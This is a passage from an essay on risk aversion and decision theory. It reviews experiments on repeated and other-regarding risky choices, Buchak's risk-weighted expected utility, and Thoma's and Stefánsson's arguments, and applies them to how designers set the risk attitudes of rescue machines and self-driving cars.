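A machine's cases will also differ from one another, unlike repeated tosses of the same coin. In *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, Moher and Koehler (2010) gave 80 students 12 chances to invest up to 100 cents in a gamble with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Students who saw three chances at a time invested more than those who saw them one at a time. Another 84 students faced gambles with slightly different odds each time, and those who saw three together did not invest more.

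Seeing choices in batches rather than one by one also made no difference when students had to take a gamble or leave it. In that experiment, 82 students chose 27 times between $60 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of winning $195 and a 67% chance of losing $5. The gamble is worth $61 on average, so its advantage is about as small as that of Accident 2 in the 34% version of Thoma's rescue. Real dispatch decisions are all-or-nothing and vary from case to case, so a human coordinator who saw them in batches might be no more willing to take risks than one who saw them one by one.

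### One patient or many

In all these experiments one person collected the whole total, whereas the results of a designer's policy are spread over many people. The closest comparison is medicine, where a doctor can consider a treatment for one patient or for everyone with the same condition.

In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians and students often decided differently for one patient than for many similar patients. In one scenario, students considered a risky but, on average, beneficial treatment for a blood condition. Those who thought about one woman recommended it more often than those who thought about many women. With money, by contrast, people are more willing to take a risk when it is repeated.

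The finding has not held up well. In 2000, DeKay and colleagues repeated the blood-condition scenario with members of the public and found an effect less than a tenth as large, which could easily have been chance. When the researchers improved the wording of the answers, people were slightly more willing to recommend treatment for the group. Hux, Levinton and Naylor had already found no evidence in 1994 that physicians' willingness to prescribe a drug to one patient differed from their willingness to recommend it in a practice guideline.

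In another experiment, 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates read about a flu strain that 600 of every 1,000 unvaccinated people would catch. They ranked nine vaccines and the option of no vaccine from best (1) to worst (10). The vaccines prevented some cases but occasionally caused a reaction "twice as bad" as the flu, and all nine were better on average than no vaccine. The "no vaccine" option had an average rank of about 8.4 among participants who imagined one patient and about 8.2 among those who imagined 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had a 78% probability of detecting an effect as large as Redelmeier and Tversky's, so the result is some evidence against an effect of that size, especially alongside the other experiments that failed to find one.

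The undergraduates also guessed how their view would change with the number of patients. Those who had ranked the options for one patient tended to say that vaccination would look better for 1,000, but the actual rankings did not match that prediction.

DeKay and Kim plausibly suggested that treating several patients is not like repeating a bet, because one patient's gain cannot offset another's loss. A person who wins $200 on one bet and loses $100 on another is $100 better off. But if a treatment adds ten years to one patient's life and takes two from another's, nobody has gained eight years. In 2005 they compared situations in which gains and losses could offset each other with situations in which they could not. As DeKay and colleagues recount, people preferred a series of favourable bets to a single one when all the money went to one person. This preference was much weaker when the money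 went to different people, when frequent-flyer miles went into separate accounts, or when a risky treatment went to different patients.

A second study by Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) fits this explanation. Physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for chronic knee pain when they imagined one patient having it repeatedly. Repeating a medical risk therefore seems to affect choices much as repeating a monetary one does, but only when the same patient faces it each time, rather than many different patients.

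This matters for the claim that caution looks reasonable in one case and wasteful in a hundred. If many people decide what is right for one patient and then apply the answer to a thousand, a proxy that copied them would stay cautious at any scale. These people may be right to refuse to add one patient's gain to another's loss, though health economists do that when they calculate whether a treatment is worth its cost. The rescue centre is a slightly different case, since its team does not injure anybody and its possible results differ only in how many people are saved.

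### Choosing for somebody else

A proxy never bears the results of its own choices, so the people most like it are those who choose for others. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It included only studies in which participants made the decision, not those about advice or prediction. Overall, people took almost the same amount of risk for others as for themselves, with an estimated difference of 0.009 standard deviations.

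The average combines opposite effects from different kinds of decisions. In medical decisions, people were more cautious for others, by about 0.30 standard deviations. In decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, they were bolder for others by 0.57 standard deviations, although all of those studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios. In decisions about money there was no overall difference, but people were more cautious for others, by 0.26 standard deviations, when every possible result was a loss.

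An older meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), had similar results. People were more cautious for others by 0.33 standard deviations when a loss was possible, and showed no reliable difference when they could only gain. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), the most recent of the three meta-analyses, also found a very small average difference, 0.10 standard deviations, although some studies of imaginary high-stakes decisions had differences of around 0.7. So people tend to be more cautious for others when health is at stake or something can be lost, but not in general. Many of a machine's riskier decisions will involve health or possible losses.

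Most of this work used students and other laypeople. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway. Financial advisers considered a pension investment, leaders at a local government organisation and a hospital considered layoffs, and a general sample of employees considered a salary negotiation. Each participant chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and the two sets of choices did not differ consistently. The first three experiments were too small to reliably detect differences much below 0.36 standard deviations, so they are evidence against a large effect in professionals but could have missed a small one.

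People did respond to wording, taking more risk in all four experiments when Mayiwar described the outcomes as losses than when he described the same outcomes as gains. A designer who wanted a machine to copy these professionals would have to decide whether to copy the choices they made under the loss description or the gain description.

People may also be cautious on behalf of others partly to protect themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear the legal consequences. They also describe an investment experiment in which people took more risk with somebody else's money until they had to account for their choices. A proxy that learned from such doctors would copy caution meant to avoid lawsuits as well as caution meant to protect patients.

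How people learn the odds can also matter. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that people who learned about monetary gambles from experience were more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. The difference disappeared when they also had a description of the gambles.

Choosing for one other person differs from setting a policy. Only 5 of the 78 comparisons that Batteux and colleagues collected involved choosing for a group, and none of those 5 was medical.

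### Common preferences and good reasons

A common preference can rest on a mistake. People who refuse a series of bets because they overestimate the chance of a loss would presumably not want a machine to repeat their error. Researchers can check for such a mistake by giving people the correct figures and seeing whether they change their minds, as many of Benartzi and Thaler's participants did. The test is less informative when people do not change their minds. The 26 who kept their 600 cents may have considered the risk and disliked it, or they may have ignored the number of plays because it was the same for both options. DeKay and colleagues think the second explanation is the most likely.

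These experiments are also limited by their small or imagined stakes. Studies that pay real money usually pay a few dollars, while studies of illness and death rely on imagined cases. Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical choices about money, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody can test this with real deaths. The experiments described here also all had a human chooser, and people may want a machine to take different risks from those they would take themselves.

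Another reason that choices about money are a poor guide to choices about lives is that people in surveys often value each additional life saved less than the one before. Some people who prefer Accident 1 may therefore give the third life less weight than the first. Few designers would want to build that weighting into a rescue service.

Thoma offers her verdicts on the rescue cases as intuitions and gives no survey data for them. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* likewise treats caution about small gambles as common and sensible, and for ethically significant choices it cites one working paper, on charitable giving. A survey could test Thoma's expectation that many people would go to Accident 1, but not her judgement that doing so a hundred times would be unreasonable, which is a claim about what people have reason to do. Most of DeKay's participants chose the certain $60 a hundred times,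 and a survey might find that most people would also choose Accident 1 a hundred times, but that result would not show that the choice was worth an average of 50 lives.

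## Risk aversion over a whole life: the argument from 2013 to 2021

A person who refuses Samuelson's bet at every relevant level of wealth cannot accept a hundred such bets and still maximise expected utility. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak presented a theory under which refusing one bet and accepting a hundred can be consistent. The debate that followed was about whether the theory still allows a person to refuse the single bet once she considers the other risks she will face in her life.

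### Buchak's formula

To calculate an ordinary expected utility, one can start from the worst possible result and add the possible improvements on it, each multiplied by its probability. Buchak keeps this procedure but first puts each probability through a function r. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the possible results from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the risk-weighted expected utility is

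REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1 and that r never falls as the probability rises. When r(p) = p, REU equals expected utility. A cautious chooser has a convex r, which gets steeper as p rises, so raising a chance from 90% to 100% matters more to her than raising it from 10% to 20%. In the most extreme case, r is 0 for every probability below 1 and only the worst result counts.

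Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². A coin toss for $100 or nothing is then worth 0.5² × $100 = $25 to someone who values every dollar equally. In Thoma's rescue case, Accident 2 is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the one life the team is certain to save at Accident 1. So the formula can describe the cautious coordinator as valuing every life equally.

In Buchak's view, r measures how a person goes about getting what she wants, and in particular how much she will risk ending up with something worse for the chance of something better. It expresses neither a belief nor a desire. A person with a low r(0.5), for example, does not think that coins tend to land badly for her. Buchak holds that rationality leaves her r up to her, just as it leaves her aims up to her.

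The same formula can be written with a weight for each result, a version that Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, argues is often easier to work with. The best result gets the weight r(p), where p is its probability. Each lower result gets the amount by which r rises when its probability is added to that of all better results. With r(p) = p², the win in one of Samuelson's bets has a weight of 0.25 and the loss a weight of 0.75, so the bet is worth 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100 = −$25.

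| Total from two bets | Probability | Weight | Total × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$400 | 1/4 | 1/16 | +$25.00 |
| +$100 | 1/2 | 8/16 | +$50.00 |
| −$200 | 1/4 | 7/16 | −$87.50 |

The sum is −$12.50, so two bets are still unacceptable but less bad than one. With three bets, the worst total, a $300 loss, has a weight of 15/64, and the REU is +$9.38.

### The lower of two draws

When r(p) = p² and utility is proportional to the amount of the good, REU equals the expected value of the lower of two independent draws from the gamble.

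1. Imagine playing the gamble twice, independently, and keeping only the lower result, M. M is at least xᵢ only if both results are, and the probability of that is Pᵢ × Pᵢ = Pᵢ².
2. The expected value of M is its lowest possible value plus each further step multiplied by the probability of reaching it. So E[M] = x₁ + P₂²(x₂ − x₁) + … + Pₙ²(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).
3. That is Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² and u(x) = x.

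Such a person values every gamble as though she would play it twice and receive the worse result. With r(p) = p³, she would receive the worst of three results. Risk managers use this family of rules and call it MINVAR. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu, 2023) includes it among its main examples.

For a single Samuelson bet, the lower of two draws is a $200 gain if both tosses win, which has a 25% chance, and a $100 loss otherwise. Its expected value is again −$25. The table shows longer series.

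| Number of bets | Expected total | REU of the series | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | +$9.38 | +$3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | +$235.70 | +$23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | +$4,154.77 | +$41.55 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | +$47,324 | +$47.32 |

The exact value of n bets is 50n − 150n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* uses the same bet and r but gives $4,004.56 for a hundred bets, which is about $150 too low. The error doesn't affect Thoma's argument, which requires only that the value be large and positive.

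A person with this r refuses one or two bets but accepts any longer series, which is the pattern Samuelson's colleague wanted. Her wealth makes no difference, because she values every dollar equally. The rescue centre's figures are the same, with one life in place of each hundred dollars. Three cases at Accident 2 are worth 3.09 lives, compared with a certain 3, and a hundred cases are worth about 141.5, compared with a certain 100.

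Few people are as cautious as r(p) = p² implies. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that someone with this r and linear utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. With r(p) = p³, she would refuse the bet if the possible gain were less than $700.

### How fast the penalty for risk shrinks

The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. If X and X′ are two independent draws from a gamble, then for a person with r(p) = p²

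REU = E[X] − ½E|X − X′|

The last term is the penalty she attaches to risk. It is a standard measure of spread, which *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) calls the Gini deviation.

Now let her play a gamble n times, independently, with an expected gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ on each play. Two independent totals differ by an amount whose average is zero and whose variance is 2nσ². For large n this difference has roughly a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the average size of a normal quantity with mean zero and standard deviation s is s√(2/π). The penalty on the whole series is therefore about

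½ × σ√(2n) × √(2/π) = σ√(n/π)

and the penalty per play is about σ/√(πn).

For a hundred of Samuelson's bets, this formula gives a penalty of 150/√(100π) = $8.46 per bet, against an exact figure of $8.45. For a single bet it gives $84.63 when the true penalty is $75, so it is only a rough guide for short series. Thoma and Weisberg calculated by computer that a normal gamble with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an REU of about 0.887. The formula gives the same value, 1 − 0.2/√π = 0.887.

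As n grows, the penalty per play goes to zero and the REU per play approaches the expected value. Buchak proved a general version of this in her book. Convergence is slow, because halving the penalty per play takes four times as many plays. An agent with this r accepts the series once μ > σ/√(πn), or equivalently once n > σ²/(πμ²). For the original rescue case, the threshold is 2.25/(0.25π) ≈ 2.9, so three cases are enough. The 34% version takes about 1,600 cases. A coordinator with this r who expected to handle 500 such cases would still rather send the team to Accident 1 every time than to Accident 2 every time.

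### Thoma's argument of 2019

Buchak's theory seems to justify being cautious about small risks one at a time and bold about many together. Thoma argues that it doesn't, because nobody ever faces small risks one at a time. Her argument has three premises.

1. *A lifetime series.* Every risky choice a person makes is one of many that she will make over her life.
2. *The whole series in view.* A decision is rational only if she has good reason to think that she would decide the same way after considering her whole series of choices.
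3. *Resolute choice.* She picks the best whole plan at the start and carries it out, even if a step in the plan is not what she would prefer when considering that step by itself.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Thoma has to decide where to eat lunch every day, though nobody will offer a hundred lunches at an unreliable restaurant as a single package. The choice between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that may be early or late also comes up repeatedly.

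The requirement to consider the whole series comes from an older debate about how much detail a decision problem should include. Leonard Savage distinguished small-world problems, which leave out some of what matters to the person, from the grand-world problem, which includes all of it. Nobody can work through the grand-world problem. But James Joyce, whom Thoma follows here, holds that a small-world decision is rational only if the person is justified in believing that the grand-world problem would have the same answer. Thoma extends this to time, so the grand-world problem includes every decision the person may get to make.

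For someone who maximises expected utility, this requirement is often harmless. If the gambles are independent and the result of one does not change how much the others matter, the value of a series is the sum of the values of its parts, and she can consider each gamble alone. REU values do not add up in this way. Suppose the commuting choice has the same utilities as Samuelson's bet, and r(p) = p². Someone who maximises REU will cycle on both days if she considers two days together, but will take the train on all three if she considers three. If she considers two days of commuting together with one similarly risky lunch, she will take the train and eat at the unreliable restaurant. Her choice changes even though the train is equally likely to be late in all three calculations, so she can't trust the answer to the smaller problem.

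This point about calculation supports a conclusion about conduct only with resolute choice, since a person can prefer a plan and still abandon it. Under the main alternative, sophisticated choice, she predicts what she will prefer at each later step and chooses now accordingly. A sophisticated person with r(p) = p² refuses every bet in a sequence of a hundred. She would also pay up to $4,154.77 at the start to bind herself to accepting them all, although she could have accepted them for nothing. Many defenders of alternatives to expected utility theory favour resolute choice because it avoids such costs. Thoma adds that people often stick to long-term plans, for instance by leaving their savings in shares when they could sell any day.

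Given the three premises, a person with a cautious r should treat small risks almost as a risk-neutral person would, at least when her utility is proportional to the good at stake. If money matters less to her as she gets more of it, she should choose approximately as an expected-utility maximiser does. REU theory then gives almost the same advice as expected utility theory, which it was supposed to replace. Samuelson's colleague, who refused the single bet, apparently didn't consider it alongside the other risks in his life. Thoma remarks that he was probably already taking less favourable gambles every day through shares in his retirement savings.

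The proof that REU per play approaches the expected value covers only repetitions of the same gamble, but real choices differ. Thoma only speculates that the result carries over to them, but this is plausible because a typical month's choices can count as one compound gamble that repeats. The penalty formula also supports it. If the gambles are independent and none is too large, the total penalty is about √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)/√π, which grows more slowly than the sum of the expected gains unless those gains become negligible. The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* notes that one decision with vastly greater stakes would determine almost the whole total, so the argument still allows a person to be cautious about a house or a career. Work since 2022 has also found long series that do not favour risk neutrality.

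### Risks that nobody chose

Two years earlier, Thoma and Weisberg had applied grand-world reasoning to the Allais paradox, the main motivating example for Buchak's theory. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, but an REU maximiser has both if r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

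Thoma and Weisberg object that even receiving a million for certain is a gamble, since the recipient may still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or meet the love of her life. They replace each sum with a normal distribution centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and repeat the calculation.

| Option | REU if the money settles everything | REU if life stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
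| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

The preference for the certain million disappears. When a person's life is already uncertain, an extra 1% chance of getting no money adds little to the overall spread of outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p and found none that restored both preferences at this standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 restored both, but a spread that small would require a person to be absurdly certain that a million dollars would leave her better off than she would normally expect to be.

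Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, gave two answers. The first is that the bell curves have the wrong shape. A million dollars makes disasters much less likely without ruling them out, so the possible results should cluster near the top, with a long tail of worse ones. With such tails and a smaller gap between the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, r(p) = p² again produces both Allais preferences, with less implausible amounts of uncertainty. The second answer is that people who consider the Allais choices accept them as described and treat the money as the final outcome, and that the reasoning REU expresses is correct for these people, even if nobody ever faces such a simple choice.

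Accepting a thought experiment as described is a fair defence of the theory as an account of how people reason. It is a weaker defence of being cautious about an actual small bet, because actual bets come on top of other risks. Suppose that a person with r(p) = p² already faces unavoidable risks to her wealth that are independent of the bet and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000. By the formula for the gap between two draws, adding one of Samuelson's bets raises her total penalty by about $6, compared with $75 if the bet were her only risk. The bet's expected gain is $50, so she should accept it, even if nobody will ever offer her another. This argument doesn't require her to plan for future bets or keep to a plan, so it is in one respect stronger than Thoma's 2019 argument. But it assumes that r applies to her total wealth, including risks unrelated to the bet.

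### The price of rejecting a premise

A defender of Buchak's theory can avoid Thoma's conclusion by rejecting one of its premises, but Thoma thinks rejecting any of them has serious drawbacks.

Perhaps rationality does not require a person to consider her whole life, and she may consider a day, a month or a decade instead. Then the same r allows almost any behaviour. A very cautious person who considers a hundred bets together will accept them, while a much bolder person who considers each bet separately may refuse them all. A third person could group the bets unevenly, accepting some and refusing others. The theory would then give people little guidance. r was also supposed to describe a steady character trait, how prudent or venturesome a person is, and it would no longer do so.

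Dropping the demand for resoluteness has similar results. Thoma grants that dropping it may be reasonable, because a person can avoid paying to bind herself by refusing the bets. But if she is free to follow her plan or abandon it, her r, utilities and beliefs together still don't determine what she will do, even when she considers her whole life.

Thoma extends this challenge to every theory that approves of the colleague's two answers, since each must value a series differently from the sum of its parts. The objection is stronger against the theory as a guide than against the person who follows it, because someone who has settled on a time horizon can be consistent within it. But the designer of a proxy has a practical problem, because specifying r(p) = p² does not determine whether a rescue machine goes to Accident 1 or Accident 2 until someone also specifies how many cases to consider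 together.

### Zhao's moral version

Thoma's argument concerns what is rational for a person given her own aims. Zhao makes a similar argument about what people morally ought to do when they are uncertain of the results. Zhao sets aside acts that break a moral prohibition, including those that actively impose a risk of harm, so the argument applies more directly to rescuers than to drivers.

In Zhao's main example, a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. Choosing the certain response seems permissible. But across 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the risky response has only about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people in total than always choosing the certain one. (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties.) A person with r(p) = p² would prefer the risky response as a policy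 for any series of at least eight outbreaks.

Zhao's argument relies on expected utility theory rather than Buchak's theory. It starts from results, including Ross's, on when a person accepts a long series of favourable gambles. To apply them to a choice between two options, Zhao imagines taking the riskier option and paying out whatever the safer one would have yielded. Each exchange has a positive expected value, so anyone who is not extraordinarily risk averse will accept a long enough series of them. The exceptions include people with exponential utility, such as someone in Zhao's example who would rather lose $50 for certain than face a one-in-10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

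A preference about a long series of choices does not determine what to do in one outbreak. Zhao connects the two through resolute choice for a person who will face many moral decisions, and through a form of rule consequentialism for a person who may face only one. Under the latter, she should follow the rule that she would most want everybody to follow. If disease control agencies around the world each face one outbreak, each may prefer the safe response for itself, yet all of them prefer that everyone take the risky one. Zhao argues that an agency that makes an exception for itself, when its position is the same as everybody else's, fails to treat the others as equals.

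Relying on resolute choice has an awkward consequence, which Zhao accepts. Someone near the end of her life may have too few decisions left for the argument to give her a reason to abandon the safe response, while a young person in an identical outbreak ought to take the risky one. Zhao compares this to a promise, which can also make the right choice depend on the past. The comparison is not fully convincing, because a private plan, unlike most promises, gives nobody else a claim on the person who made it. The appeal to a rule for everyone avoids the problem of age, but it assumes that a moral agent should care about the total over all the outbreaks, which the people in any one outbreak might dispute.

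### Stefánsson's reply: each self chooses alone

A person who accepts that she should consider her whole life may still be unable to act on her conclusion. In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) grants Thoma's point about the long view, at least for the sake of argument, but denies that it changes what a rational person does. She can intend today to accept tomorrow's bet, but she cannot accept it until tomorrow. Stefánsson therefore divides her into a series of "time-slices", one for each bet, and treats them as players in a game. The division is a way of speaking and does not depend on any theory of personal identity.

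Suppose r(p) = p² and she faces three bets, learning the result of each before the next.

1. At the third bet, the earlier wins and losses are already part of her wealth and do not affect her preference. Accepting is worth −$25 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses.
2. At the second bet, she foresees that refusal. The second bet will therefore be the last one she takes, if she takes it, and she faces −$25 against $0 again. She refuses. If she could have counted on accepting the third bet, accepting the second as well would have been worth −$12.50 against −$25, and she would have accepted.
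3. At the first bet, she foresees both refusals and refuses too. If she could have counted on accepting the other two, accepting would have been worth +$9.38 against −$12.50.

She ends up with nothing, although at the start she preferred all three bets to none. With a hundred bets, the same reasoning leads her to give up a series she values at more than $4,000.

The last self is like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if all cooperated. The early selves are in a slightly different position, because they would cooperate if they could rely on the later ones. Stefánsson compares the outcome to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly ruin a shared pasture. The argument also offers an answer to Thoma's worry about steady character. A rational person with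 these preferences refuses every bet whether she takes the long view or the short one, so her behaviour is easy to predict.

Thoma had anticipated part of this. If the series has no known end, there is no last bet from which to reason backwards, and Thoma argues that even a sophisticated chooser will then accept, provided that she is likely enough to face the gamble several more times. This seems too quick, because the steps above show that she gains from accepting only if she expects to accept later bets as well. If she expects to refuse them, she should refuse now, so refusing every time is as self-supporting as accepting every time. Uncertainty about the end removes the proof that she must refuse, but it gives her no reason to expect that she will accept later bets.

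The unavoidable risks in Thoma and Weisberg's examples create a greater difficulty for Stefánsson. The argument has to start with the last self refusing the bet, but the calculation with the $1,000 standard deviation showed that she would accept it if she had enough other uncertainty about her wealth. So the tragedy is most convincing for someone who judges each bet in isolation from the rest of her finances, or whose other risks are small.

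Resolute choice would also prevent the tragedy, but Stefánsson thinks it is never rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time. Anyone who recommends it to a single person must also explain why two separate players in a prisoner's dilemma should not be resolute, since a person at one time cannot control her choices at another, just as one player cannot control the other. A few philosophers, including Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, accept that cooperation can be rational even between separate players. Zhao replies that a person who ignores her long-term preferences whenever they become inconvenient is not really thinking of herself as someone who exists over time. Stefánsson and Zhao disagree about what a person owes to her own earlier plans, which cannot be settled by calculating REU.

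Stefánsson does describe two ways for the agent to escape without choosing irrationally, and borrows Garrett Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion" for them. The agent can turn the sequence into a single choice by accepting or refusing all hundred bets at once. Or she can remove her option to refuse later, as Ulysses bound himself in advance by having his crew tie him to the mast.

### A machine with a fixed policy

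Both escapes are easier for a machine's designer than for a person. A designer who decides before release that a rescue machine will always go to Accident 2 makes one choice about the whole series. If the machine simply carries out that policy, it has no later preference that could make it deviate. Stefánsson's argument does not mention machines, but one can reasonably infer from it that a fixed policy avoids the tragedy.

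The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) distinguishes a static risk measure, which judges the result at one fixed time, from a nested one, which is built from separate judgements at each step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) notes that using a static measure for a sequence of decisions often leads to a "precommitment strategy", a plan that is best at the start but may not look best later. Following such a plan amounts to resolute choice. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) instead uses sophisticated choice, treating the problem as a game between the current self and all future selves.

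The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of r. If a program applies r(p) = p² to the total from a hundred Samuelson bets, the series is worth +$4,155. If it applies r at every bet and carries the result back to the one before, each bet subtracts $25 and the series is worth −$2,500. If it reassesses only after every third bet, each group of three adds $9.38. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on training programs to hedge financial risks, points out that the value of a nested objective generally depends on how often the program rebalances. A designer could therefore make a machine much more cautious by having it make decisions more often.

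The entropic risk measure, which corresponds to the exponential utility of a person with constant absolute risk aversion, is an exception. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites a proof that, within a broad class of measures, only this one gives the same answer whether it is applied step by step or to the whole series. A designer who uses it has no commitment problem but also gets no benefit from repetition.

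If the machine learns each result before the next choice, the best fixed policy may also depend on what has happened so far. With r(p) = p² and three of Samuelson's bets, accepting all three is worth $9.38, but accepting until the first win and then stopping is worth $10.94. In the rescue case, the corresponding policy would send the team to Accident 2 until it had succeeded there once, and then to Accident 1. To follow it, the machine would have to keep a running total. *Distributional Deep Hedging* describes adding the accumulated reward to the program's information as the established way to pursue a static objective. A person keeping track of her own winnings might find such a plan sensible, but it would be harder to explain to three people at a later Accident 2 that the team did not come because an earlier rescue had succeeded.

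The escape also works only while the policy stays fixed. If a designer retrains the machine every month, an operator can override it, or the agent makes a new plan before every decision, then someone or something can again depart from the original plan. A designer who reconsidered the policy shortly before the machine's retirement, with one or two rescues left, would be in the position of Stefánsson's last self, and with r(p) = p² would switch the machine to Accident 1.

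## Whom the machine stands in for: Thoma's moral proxy problem of 2022

A designer who fixes a rescue machine's policy in advance avoids the tragedy Stefánsson describes, but still has to decide whose attitude to risk the policy should reflect. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. It is often unclear whether a machine acts for a low-level agent, such as its user, or a high-level agent, such as its designer.

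The problem raises the questions of who should answer for the harm a machine causes, and whether the designer should describe the machine's choice as a single rescue or as all the rescues such machines will carry out. Thoma is mainly interested in the second question. Answering one doesn't settle the other. For example, a car company could build its cars around its best estimate of what their owners would want, without letting the owners change anything. It would then describe each choice from the owner's position but keep most of the responsibility itself.

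### Risk neutrality as the standard design

Designers usually begin with an objective function, which scores each possible result by how well it meets the machine's goals. A self-driving car's function might include arriving quickly, saving fuel and avoiding accidents, with weights that set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. The designer then programs or trains the machine to maximise the expected score. Thoma points out that the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines a rational agent as one that does this.

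If the score measures the real value of the results, this design rules out pure risk aversion. Thoma describes this as a substantial moral choice that designers rarely acknowledge, without calling it a mistake. A careful person may send the team to Accident 1, but a standard machine never will, even though it has no information that the person lacks.

### The lane case, once and 100,000 times

Rescue coordinators seldom face a choice between two fatal accidents, so Thoma adds an example that might come up more often. A self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway, approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. Another car, with two passengers, is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will fall into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that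 kills both passengers of the other car. The self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way.

Staying in the lane leads to 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes to 0.002, so a risk-neutral machine changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people would stay, even after reflection, because staying rules out killing two people. As with the rescue, Thoma finds this choice neither irrational nor immoral.

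Now suppose a designer settles many such cases at once. The table assumes that all the hazards are independent. Where the last two columns add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the probability that both policies kill the same number of people.

| Number of cases | Expected deaths if every car stays | Expected deaths if every car changes lanes | Chance that staying kills more | Chance that changing lanes kills more |
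|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 87% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Thoma considers 100,000 cases and compares each policy's total with 250 deaths. The total has a standard deviation of about 17 deaths if every car stays and about 20 if every car changes lanes. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 people is about 0.14%, slightly higher than the "<0.1%" in the chapter, but this small error doesn't affect the argument. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%, as Thoma says.

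However, this near-certainty requires a very large number of cases. After 10,000 cases, there is still an 11% chance that changing lanes will have killed more people. Errors shared by every copy of the software would make the result even less certain.

Thoma concludes that a proxy for a high-level agent should be risk neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly produces better totals. A proxy for a low-level agent should sometimes be cautious, or at least let its user make it cautious. Samuelson's colleague had to explain how one person could refuse a single bet and accept a hundred. That explanation isn't needed here, because the driver faces a single case while the designer faces all 100,000. In an earlier abstract for a talk on the subject, Thoma described people's attitudes to small and large gambles as inconsistent. The chapter's version is better, since each party can be consistent.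 But the designer can give the car only one program for this situation, so one party's reasonable judgement will be overridden.

### How much caution the lane case needs

The rescue and the lane case look like two examples of the same attitude, but Buchak's formula shows that they need different kinds of caution. Let each death have a utility of −1. The REU of staying is then −[1 − r(0.997)], and the REU of changing lanes is −2[1 − r(0.999)]. The car stays only if

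1 − r(0.997) < 2[1 − r(0.999)]

A chooser gives a bad result with probability q a weight of 1 − r(1 − q). Staying makes a fatal accident three times as likely but half as deadly, so a cautious chooser stays only if tripling the accident's small probability less than doubles its weight.

With r(p) = p², it almost exactly triples the weight, because the function is nearly straight close to p = 1 and so roughly doubles the weight of both small risks, leaving their ratio almost unchanged. A car with this r changes lanes, but a rescue centre with the same r sends its team to Accident 1.

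If r(p) = pᵏ, higher whole-number powers give the same answer until k reaches 482. An approximation shows why k must be so large. Let a stand for 0.999ᵏ. Since 0.997 is very nearly 0.999³, the condition becomes 1 − a³ < 2(1 − a). Dividing by 1 − a gives a² + a < 1, so a must be below 0.618, which requires k to be about 481. Someone with k = 482 would rather save one person for certain than have a 99% chance of saving a hundred.

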